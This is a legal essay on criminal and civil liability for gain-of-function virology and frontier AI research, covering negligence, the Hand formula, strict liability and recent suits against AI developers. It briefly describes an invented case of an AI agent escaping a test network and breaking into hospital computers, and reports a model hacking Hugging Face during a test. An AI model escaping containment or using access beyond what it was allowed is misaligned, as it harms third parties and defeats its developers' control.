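# Criminal and civil liability for ultra-hazardous research: gain-of-function virology and frontier AI development

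## The two fields of research and the law's levels of fault

The law holds people responsible for harm in two main ways. Under criminal law the state punishes them, and under civil law the people they injured make them pay. Both are hard to apply to ultra-hazardous research, which is scientific and technical work that could kill large numbers of people who never agreed to the risk. Two fields fit this description best at present. Gain-of-function virologists alter viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some of their own staff think that later models could kill everyone. Most of the legal rules that apply to either field are much older than the field, and courts developed them in cases about bad drivers, leaking reservoirs and unsafe factories.

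### Gain-of-function research

In biology, a gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen constantly in nature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term entered public policy debate in 2011 because of two projects on H5N1 bird flu. That virus killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories looked for the genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that they made viruses that were more transmissible and do not occur in nature. In policy and law, "gain-of-function research" has since come to mean only experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

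Supporters argue that viruses will mutate whether or not anyone studies them, and that knowing the dangerous mutations in advance helps with surveillance and vaccines. Critics reply that safer methods could yield much of the same knowledge, and that an escaped strain could start the kind of pandemic the work is supposed to prevent. In July 2026 the United States Government largely sided with the critics. Its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defined by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would hamper the response to future outbreaks (quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign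 collaboration*).

The ban applies only to federal funding, and privately funded work remains lawful. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Liability may be one of the few outside checks on that private research.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made the best-known estimate of the risk of a laboratory accident, for influenza strains that are both virulent and easy to catch. They started with US records of work on the most tightly regulated pathogens, which list four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple outbreak models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off uncontrolled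 spread. They multiplied the two figures to get a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year. To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of humanity, as past influenza pandemics did, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

"Expected" here means an average, and in at least 999 years out of 1,000 nobody outside the building would notice anything. The article gives the pandemic's death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million looks like a slip, because the article's own inputs give a low end of about 17 million, which is also roughly what the expected 2,000 requires. The two authors acknowledged the estimate's weak points. Many of these laboratories take more precautions than level 3 demands, and a strain that spreads among ferrets, the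 usual test animal, may not spread among people. On the other hand, their count of laboratory-years included sites at other biosafety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was, and some countries have laxer standards than the United States.

Fouchier, a virologist who runs such experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that none of the infections in the US records involved a virus. He started with a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years and reduced it for his own laboratory's precautions: tenfold for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs; about threefold for vaccination; and fivefold for antiviral drugs. For a staff of ten, this gave less than one infection in a million years. He then reduced the chance of onward spread a hundredfold because a vaccinated and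 treated worker would shed less virus, another hundredfold for quarantine, and by half because the strains suited ferrets better than humans. He concluded that an infection that spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty million. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the tenfold reduction arbitrary and said that the data supported perhaps a five- to eightfold cut in infectiousness, not a hundredfold one. They added that the recorded infection rate already reflected vaccines and prompt treatment for many pathogens, so subtracting them again counted them twice. Their strongest point concerned three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In each, staff wrongly believed that dangerous material was harmless and moved it out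 of containment, where airtight cabinets offered no protection.

Lipsitch and Inglesby have the stronger argument about method, since most of the gap between the two figures comes from factors that nobody had measured, but that does not make their own range right. The US National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risk independently, but it could not produce an absolute figure. Two of its staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later explained why in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. They found that human error was the largest part of the risk, but hardly anyone had measured it in biological laboratories, so they had to borrow error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They still thought a serious accident extremely unlikely. Judges and juries today have no agreed figure to use.

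### Frontier AI development

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts a vast number of a model's internal settings until it performs well, rather than having someone write its behaviour line by line. The developer finds out what the model can do by testing it, sometimes with the safeguards off. Many models now also work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on real computers without a person approving each step. Harm can come from people misusing a model or from a model doing something its developer never intended.

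Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports an exchange from September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human goals), replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from existing models was low, but he worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for which he said Anthropic did not yet have an alignment plan.

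Anthropic's official position is milder. According to Maxwell's summary of its August 2026 safety report, the company saw a low risk that highly capable AI would carry out research on its own with catastrophic results, but was less confident of this than before. This assessment and Hubinger's statement can both be true, because they concern different things. However, Coxon also alleged that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and admit in private that they are afraid. If so, a prosecutor would have strong reason to seek their private messages.

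Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement about systems that do not exist yet, and it is not based on a record of past events. It does not measure the same thing as the virologists' figures. It also covers the whole world's AI development over ten years, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is for one laboratory in one year. Courts try particular defendants for particular acts, so they need a figure more like Lipsitch and Inglesby's. No one has produced a comparable number for a single training run or test.

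### What makes both fields hard for the law

The first difficulty is that courts mostly impose liability after someone has been hurt. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, almost every careless team will go a whole career without being sued or prosecuted. If the disaster does happen, the harm may far exceed what the people responsible could pay for.

Victims in either field may live in any country, and software crosses borders even faster than a virus. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, observe that a gain-of-function accident can harm members of the public anywhere, as well as the laboratory's own workers. A person who falls ill in Lagos because of an experiment in Wisconsin has to find a court that will hear the claim, and probably caught the virus through a chain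 of other people.

The third problem is that researchers hold most of the evidence. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) said that only 20% of laboratory infections have a recognised cause. Often there is no dropped tube or needle stick for anyone to remember. Ritterson and Casagrande found that the US had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents and that institutions were reluctant to share what they knew. Fault may be unclear even when the source of an outbreak is known. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains from a site at Pirbright in England, but Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody could show negligence by a specific party.

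An AI developer likewise holds the test results, the logs of what its agents did and the internal messages about whether to go ahead. Outsiders see only what it chooses or is required to show them. Maxwell reports that Anthropic had not shared what was then its latest model with safety bodies outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Civil and criminal liability

The person who suffered the harm brings a civil case, or their family does after a death. Most of the relevant civil claims are torts, wrongs for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States the plaintiff normally has to prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. English courts use much the same standard, called the balance of probabilities. The usual remedy is money, but a court can also order a defendant to stop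 doing something. In some cases it adds punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter.

In a criminal case, a prosecutor acting for the state decides whether to bring charges, whatever the victims would prefer, and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted person can be imprisoned or fined, and a convicted company can be fined. The same accident can lead to both a criminal and a civil case, and a defendant whom a jury acquits may still lose the civil suit, because the plaintiff has less to prove. France joins the two more closely than the common-law countries do, by letting a victim enter the prosecution as a civil party and ask the criminal court for damages.

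### Levels of fault

A plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove more or less about the defendant's attitude to the risk, depending on which legal rule applies. There are five levels of fault, and the example of a driver whose brakes fail can illustrate them all.

Strict liability is the lowest level and requires no fault. Under this rule, the driver pays even if the brakes were serviced on time and failed anyway. The rule does not apply to ordinary road accidents in most places, but tort law does apply it to a short list of activities it treats as abnormally dangerous.

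Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. If a driver skips the yearly service, for example, it makes no difference whether they realise that this is risky.

Gross negligence is a much worse degree of the same failing, bad enough that the law treats it as deserving more than ordinary damages, and sometimes as a crime. Suppose the driver had ignored a loud grinding noise for months. It may never have occurred to the driver that the brakes would fail, though anyone else would have thought of it.

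Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, as when a driver takes a car into heavy traffic after a mechanic has warned that the brakes could fail at any moment. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Whether research meets that definition depends heavily on what "substantial" means when the chance of harm is tiny but the possible harm is enormous. American courts do not always distinguish gross negligence from recklessness, but the difference matters a great deal for research, because scientists who wrote down a danger and carried on may be reckless, while those who never considered it are not.

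Intention is the highest level, as when the driver aims the car at someone. The Model Penal Code has a separate category for people who do not want the result but know that it is practically certain to follow. Neither is likely to describe a researcher whose experiment goes wrong, so the disputes in both fields are about the four lower levels.

Nearly every serious crime has a conduct element (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*), and the prosecution must prove both. The conduct element is what the defendant did or failed to do, together with any result the offence requires. The mental element is the state of mind that must accompany it. Manslaughter requires a death, while reckless endangerment requires only that the defendant recklessly put others in danger of death or serious injury. A driver who knows the brakes are faulty and gets home without hitting anybody has therefore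 not committed manslaughter, but may well have committed reckless endangerment.

### Two invented cases

In the laboratory case, a team is making an influenza strain more transmissible. It works at a lower biosafety level than it recommended in its own written risk assessment. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service explains, the institution doing the research determines the appropriate level, so no outside body forced this choice on the team. A worker catches the strain and passes it on before anyone notices, and 40 people die. Genetic sequencing ties every death to the team's virus. In the harmless variant, the worker is exposed but never becomes infected.

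In the test-network case, a frontier AI developer tests what a new agent can do by lowering the agent's safeguards and running it on a network that the developer believes is sealed off from the internet. But someone has misconfigured one connection, and the agent gets out and breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital's systems fail, and three patients die. The developer's logs show what the agent did. In the harmless variant, hospital staff restore the systems before any patient is harmed. Such an escape is plausible. Maxwell reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test in an isolated environment.

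The virologists worked below the containment level advised by a warning in their own files. That points towards recklessness, although they may say that they read the warning and honestly disagreed with it. The AI developer mistakenly believed that its network was closed, which looks more like negligence, or perhaps gross negligence if a simple check would have revealed the connection. But it lowered the safeguards on purpose, and a prosecutor would want to know why it did so without first making sure that the network was closed.

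The harmless variants involve the same conduct and state of mind as the fatal versions, but no one is injured, so there would be no loss to compensate in an ordinary suit for death or illness. Any penalty would have to come from the criminal law or a regulator.

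## Negligence and the duty to take reasonable care

In the fatal versions of both invented cases, the bereaved families would probably first sue for negligence. It is the broadest tort, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls it the only one that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

A plaintiff has to prove five elements. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it. The breach must have caused the harm in fact, and the connection between them must be close enough for liability to be fair, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. The plaintiff must also have suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates.

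### Duty

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty does not depend on a contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The families of the dead hospital patients can therefore sue the AI developer even though the patients never used its model.

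The duty sometimes includes guarding a dangerous thing against criminals. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to protect it from thieves who might use it to kill. Ramakrishnan cites the case to argue that AI developers must take care to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Judges can make exceptions on grounds of policy. The California Supreme Court did so in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a suit by a woman who said her husband had caught Covid-19 at work and infected her. The court accepted that such harm was foreseeable but ruled that employers owe workers' households no duty to prevent the spread of the virus, because the burden on employers and society would be intolerable. The virologists' lawyers would cite this ruling, since most of the 40 victims in the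 laboratory case also caught the virus at second hand or later. The families could answer that Covid-19 threatened nearly every workplace, whereas very few laboratories make influenza strains more transmissible. That is a good answer, but a judge might still hesitate to recognise a duty to the whole world. Judges have also ruled on duty in Covid-19 suits against EcoHealth Alliance, a US organisation that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan.

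### Breach and the Hand formula

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is reasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L).

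In the test-network case, suppose that checking the network's seal would have cost $200,000. Without the check, the agent had a 1-in-500 chance of escaping, and an escape would do $500 million of damage on average. P times L is then $1 million, five times the cost of the check, so the developer was negligent to skip it. No check finds every fault, so P should strictly be the amount by which the check lowers the probability of escape. Even so, this check would be worth its cost if it caught more than one fault in five.

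The developer may object that nobody knew the chance was 1 in 500, and may well be right. The plaintiff can then point out that, at these prices, skipping the check makes sense only if the chance of escape was below 1 in 2,500. A jury does not need its own estimate to decide whether the developer had any good reason to believe the chance was that low. Developers have found it harder to claim that such escapes are far-fetched since an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

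Working backwards helps less when the experts' estimates are very far apart, as Lipsitch and Inglesby's are from Fouchier's. Suppose the safer containment level costs $5 million a year and removes most of the risk, and a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value US regulators use. Even at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, 2,000 expected deaths a year, P times L is $20 billion a year. That would justify almost any precaution and perhaps rule out the experiment. On Fouchier's figure of less than once in 33 billion years, P times L is at most about $420,000 a year, even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people. Whether the safer level is worth its cost therefore depends on which expert the jury believes. However, Fouchier's figure assumes his own laboratory's precautions, so a team that worked below the containment level it had recommended could not easily rely on it.

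Juries seldom do this arithmetic. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes and which contains no formula, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They can rely on more ordinary evidence, such as the virologists' written risk assessment. A defendant's internal documents do not set the legal standard, but the virologists would struggle to persuade a jury that reasonable care did not require a precaution they had recommended.

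Other common-law countries weigh similar factors, with some differences over very small risks. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), an appeal about a ship that leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council in London held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk without a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002 also requires a plaintiff to show that the risk was "not insignificant". A virologist there could argue that a one-in-a-million chance fails this test, however many people might die.

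### Industry custom and voluntary AI standards

Following industry practice, which defendants often cite, is not a complete defence to negligence. Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that courts have the last word on what care requires. Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a suitable set was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

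The weight courts give to industry custom matters in frontier AI because a handful of companies set the custom, and any of them may one day be the defendant. If none of them paid for a check like the one in the test-network case, the developer could use that as evidence that skipping it was reasonable, but a jury could still find the whole industry careless. A developer that falls below the custom faces greater legal risk. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, even when the standards are voluntary. They usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

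Voluntary standards help plaintiffs more than they protect developers. California and New York now require large developers to publish their safety protocols, which makes it easier to spot when a developer departs from its own. A developer that promised a careful check and then skipped it would probably look worse to a jury than one that had promised very little.

### Causation and damage

To prove factual causation, a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach, not just that the defendant's activity caused it. Sequencing ties all 40 deaths to the virologists' strain, but the families must also show that the higher biosafety level would probably have prevented the first infection. If the worker caught the virus through a tear in a type of glove that both levels allow, the choice of the lower level may have made no difference. In the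 test-network case, the families have to show that the check would have found the open connection, and the developer's records may make that fairly easy.

Proximate cause excludes harms that are too remote, usually because nobody could have foreseen them. A criminal's act can break the chain of causation, though van der Merwe and colleagues note that the modern trend is to excuse the defendant only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI companies' public warnings about misuse may therefore be used as evidence that they foresaw it. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

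In the test-network case, no criminal's actions come between the developer's conduct and the harm to patients. The developer might blame the agent's unexpected behavior, but a 2025 California statute bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

The last element is damage. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property well, but gives much less protection against emotional distress or purely financial loss. In the harmless variant of the test-network case, the hospital spends heavily on restoring its systems, but it may have no negligence claim for that expense unless it can show damage to its property.

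### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main tort for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which frontier AI products run. Many legal scholars think negligence fits AI poorly and would replace it with something stricter. He first argues that these models can cause harm in so many ways that only a general rule will cover them all. For example, someone might steal a model's weights, or a developer might lend a dangerous but non-defective model to an unreliable partner. Developers also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. A duty of reasonable care applies to each of these cases without any change in the law.

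Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence takes account of benefits that developers do not capture. Suppose a user asks a model how much of a common medicine is safe. Most people who ask will use the answer sensibly, but a few may use it to harm themselves. If the developer had to pay for every overdose, its cheapest course would be to make the model refuse, and the public would lose useful advice from which the developer earns almost nothing. This loss is one of his main objections to strict liability. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan concedes that legal costs and mistaken verdicts would still make developers somewhat too cautious, but judges can dismiss weak claims early.

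The argument is convincing for medical advice, but it hardly helps the developer in the test-network case, since the public gains nothing from a skipped check. It applies better to virology, where most of the benefit from any better vaccines would go to people who will never pay the laboratory. But supporters and critics disagree about whether the work does lead to better vaccines.

One of Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes to existing law is a wider duty of care. If a carelessly tested sales agent defrauds a customer, current negligence law may give the customer nothing, because the loss is purely financial. He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a human did them. He points out that developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that they make their agents, whereas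 employers only hire their staff. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who committed fraud. Ramakrishnan also suggests that courts could borrow from the federal anti-hacking statute when an agent breaks into a database and the owner has to pay for an investigation. Such a duty might let the hospital recover its costs even in the harmless variant.

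Ramakrishnan calls the other change a behavioural malfunction doctrine. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from certain accidents. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how it came to fall. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could reach the jury with no further proof of breach, though the jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as conduct that violates clear public expectations of safety. An AI agent's break-in to a hospital's computers would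 be a malfunction under either definition.

### Proving what happened inside a closed laboratory

The malfunction doctrine partly addresses the objection that victims cannot find out what a laboratory or an AI company did wrong. The defendant holds the records, and outsiders may not understand them. Ramakrishnan adds that independent experts may be reluctant to testify because many used to work at the frontier companies, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

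He replies that a plaintiff rarely has to explain a model's inner workings. Courts decide cases about human error without understanding the brain, and they can judge a developer by its testing, its policies and its decision to go ahead. Once a suit survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiff can demand internal documents through discovery. French victims who join a criminal case as civil parties can instead use evidence that the state's investigators have gathered.

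Causation is harder to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that a plaintiff may be able to prove that a developer skipped a safety test but not that the test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules of proof when the breach is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeal court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a particular harm, and that harm follows, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The virologists' families could use the same reasoning, because higher containment is meant to prevent infections like this one.

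These answers work fairly well when the defendant is known and its conduct is in doubt, but they help much less when victims cannot tell whose virus or model hurt them. Sequencing is of little use if the laboratory never shared the sequence of its strain, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may have no logs of how people use it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman who loses her bank login to a thief and never learns that AI was involved. Even knowing the site may not be enough, as at Pirbright, where more than one party could have been at fault for the leak. Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law alone is not enough and calls for regulation before harm occurs, partly because he thinks the fear of being sued discourages developers from looking for risks.

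### Product liability

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid proving carelessness by suing over a defective product. US product liability law asks whether the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, though several of the tests for a defect come close to negligence in practice. The law generally applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed commercially, so it would not cover the virologists' strain or an agent that escaped during an internal test. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems. A person who suffers injury or certain other losses must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume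 a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules ease the closed-laboratory problem for people harmed by a commercial AI product. The directive would probably not cover a model that its developer has neither marketed nor put into service.

### The first suits against AI developers

The earliest major case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge let his mother's main claims go forward and treated the chatbot as a product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether they had been negligent.

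In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Ramakrishnan cites the complaint as evidence that plaintiffs will have ample incentive to look for specific proof of carelessness, even if a malfunction doctrine means they don't need it. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, which disputes breach, and that Raine had an existing mental illness, which disputes causation.

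A California court is now handling *Raine* together with similar cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that covered eight of them. Five allege wrongful death, and four rely on negligence per se, a rule that treats the breach of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a separate federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself blames ChatGPT for both deaths. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records that a judge let the case proceed in April 2026, but the judge was deciding whether a parallel state case made it unnecessary, not who was at fault.

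These cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product and how much testing reasonable care requires before a release. They offer less guidance on a disaster that kills thousands of strangers. Each death suit concerns one or two victims and a user whose conversations with the chatbot can serve as evidence, whereas the hospital patients never communicated with the agent that killed them. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it unfair or socially undesirable. Institutions that bear indirect costs may also struggle to recover them. A California appeals court has refused to revive negligence claims that four school districts brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

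The closest match to the test-network case is a count in Iowa's suit against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general, including Iowa's, sued the company on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits cite the Hugging Face break-in. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, not that it was careless, but Iowa added a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents.

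## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A laboratory or developer that took every reasonable precaution is not liable in negligence, however many people die. Under strict liability, it can be liable despite those precautions if a court classes the activity as abnormally dangerous. Victims still have to prove causation, and the harm must be of the kind that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. For example, a blasting company is not strictly liable when one of its lorries runs over a pedestrian.

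The rule would help the families in both invented cases. In the virology case, sequencing already ties the deaths to the experiment, so the families would no longer need to show that a higher biosafety level would have stopped the first infection. The hospital patients' families could rely on the developer's logs without proving that a check would have found the open connection.

### From a burst reservoir to the Restatements

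The doctrine began with the House of Lords' 1868 decision in *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands had created a reservoir on his land. The water burst through an abandoned mine shaft into Thomas Fletcher's coal mines and left them unusable. The Lords held Rylands liable even though he was not at fault. English lawyers took from the case the rule that defendants are liable when something they bring onto land escapes and does damage, provided that it was likely to do damage if it escaped, the use of the land was "non-natural", and the damage was of a foreseeable kind.

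English judges have since narrowed the rule so much that it would help neither group of families. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confirmed that it does not cover death or personal injury. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994, and in 2011 Ontario's appeal court refused to extend it to ultrahazardous activities in general. French law favors victims much more. Since a 1930 ruling, anyone with custody of a thing has been liable for the damage it causes, without proof of fault and whether or not the thing is dangerous. A strain in a laboratory freezer could plausibly qualify, but it is less clear that software would.

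In the United States, the doctrine grew through the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute publishes and that state courts may adopt. The first, in 1938, used the word "ultrahazardous". Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) replaced it with "abnormally dangerous" and gave judges six factors to weigh:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
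2. the likelihood that any harm will be great
3. the inability to remove the risk by taking reasonable care
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
5. how inappropriate the activity is to the place where it happens
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Under Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The activity's value to the community, a factor in the *Restatement (Second)*, was deliberately dropped. States differ over which version they follow, and that could decide a case about research.

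### Why blasting qualifies and a chemical shipment did not

Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. Even an expert cannot be sure where the force of an explosion will go, and few people use dynamite. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, tunnel contractors set off 194 sticks of dynamite, wrecking a Brooklyn garage 125 feet away. The owner offered no evidence that they had been careless. Since 1893, New York had allowed recovery without such evidence only if the blast threw rocks or other material onto the property. The state's highest court abandoned that rule and made blasters liable without fault, as most other states already had.

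In January 1979 American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, into a railway car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. Moran, the trial judge, put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and noted that about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily. The railroad that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on the clean-up and sued Cyanamid. In 1987, in *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co.*, the trial court held the company strictly liable. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, the court relied partly on the homes next to the yard and partly on how bad a spill could be, even if one was unlikely.

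A federal appeals court reversed the decision. Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*, reasoned that acrylonitrile does not leak from a sound and properly maintained car, so somebody had been careless and negligence law could deal with the accident. He added that strict liability depends on whether the activity, not the substance, is abnormally dangerous. Cyanamid's activity was shipping, and holding shippers strictly liable would probably not have rerouted the trains, because the rail network runs through cities. He contrasted this with an 1822 case in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and no amount of care would have helped because he could not steer.

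Many scholars treat *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (7th Cir. 1990) as the leading modern account of the doctrine, and courts that follow it seldom find an activity abnormally dangerous. The court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical spill from a railroad tank car because reasonable care could have prevented it. It contrasted the spill with *Guille v. Swan* (N.Y. 1822), which held a balloonist liable for damage to the garden where he landed, since no amount of care would have let him control where the balloon came down. Plaintiffs suing over gain-of-function or frontier AI research would have to persuade a judge that the work, like ballooning in 1822, remains highly dangerous even when done with reasonable care.

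### Applying the factors to viruses and AI

A pandemic from any one influenza laboratory is improbable, but the harm could be immense. Under the Second Restatement's commentary, an activity can qualify as abnormally dangerous even though an accident is unlikely, if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. Making influenza more transmissible easily qualifies if Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk is right, but a judge who accepted Fouchier's estimate could fairly call the risk ordinary. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer have no such figures and would have to rely heavily on developers' own warnings, many of which concern systems that do not exist yet.

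The effect of reasonable care is the hardest issue for virology. Defence lawyers would say that human error, which Ritterson and Casagrande identified as the largest part of the risk, puts laboratory accidents in the same class as the badly kept tank car. The families could answer that even conscientious people make a few mistakes over thousands of hours of work, and that these are a highly significant risk when the result may be a pandemic. The families' reading seems better, because the test concerns the risk that remains when everyone is careful. But the more firmly the virologists in the laboratory case insisted that proper containment makes the work safe, the worse it would look that they had worked below the containment level they recommended.

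For AI, how well care can prevent harm depends on the stage of development. A developer can largely prevent escapes during testing by sealing the network and checking the seal, so a judge who followed Posner might apply negligence rather than strict liability to the test-network case. A released model is much harder to make safe, because millions of people can look for ways around its safeguards.

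However, strict liability is harder to apply to released models, because the activity must be uncommon. *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 2018) shows how broadly American courts can read "common": they have applied the word to operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances, storing petroleum and displaying fireworks. Under the Third Restatement, even a single company's activity can be common if it is pervasive in the community, as an electricity supplier's wires are. A popular chatbot fits that description quite well, but training a frontier model does not, because so few companies can afford it. AI plaintiffs therefore have more difficulty than virology plaintiffs, since AI is most common after release, when care works least well. Very few laboratories make influenza strains more transmissible, although their lawyers would surely define the activity more broadly, as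 "influenza research".

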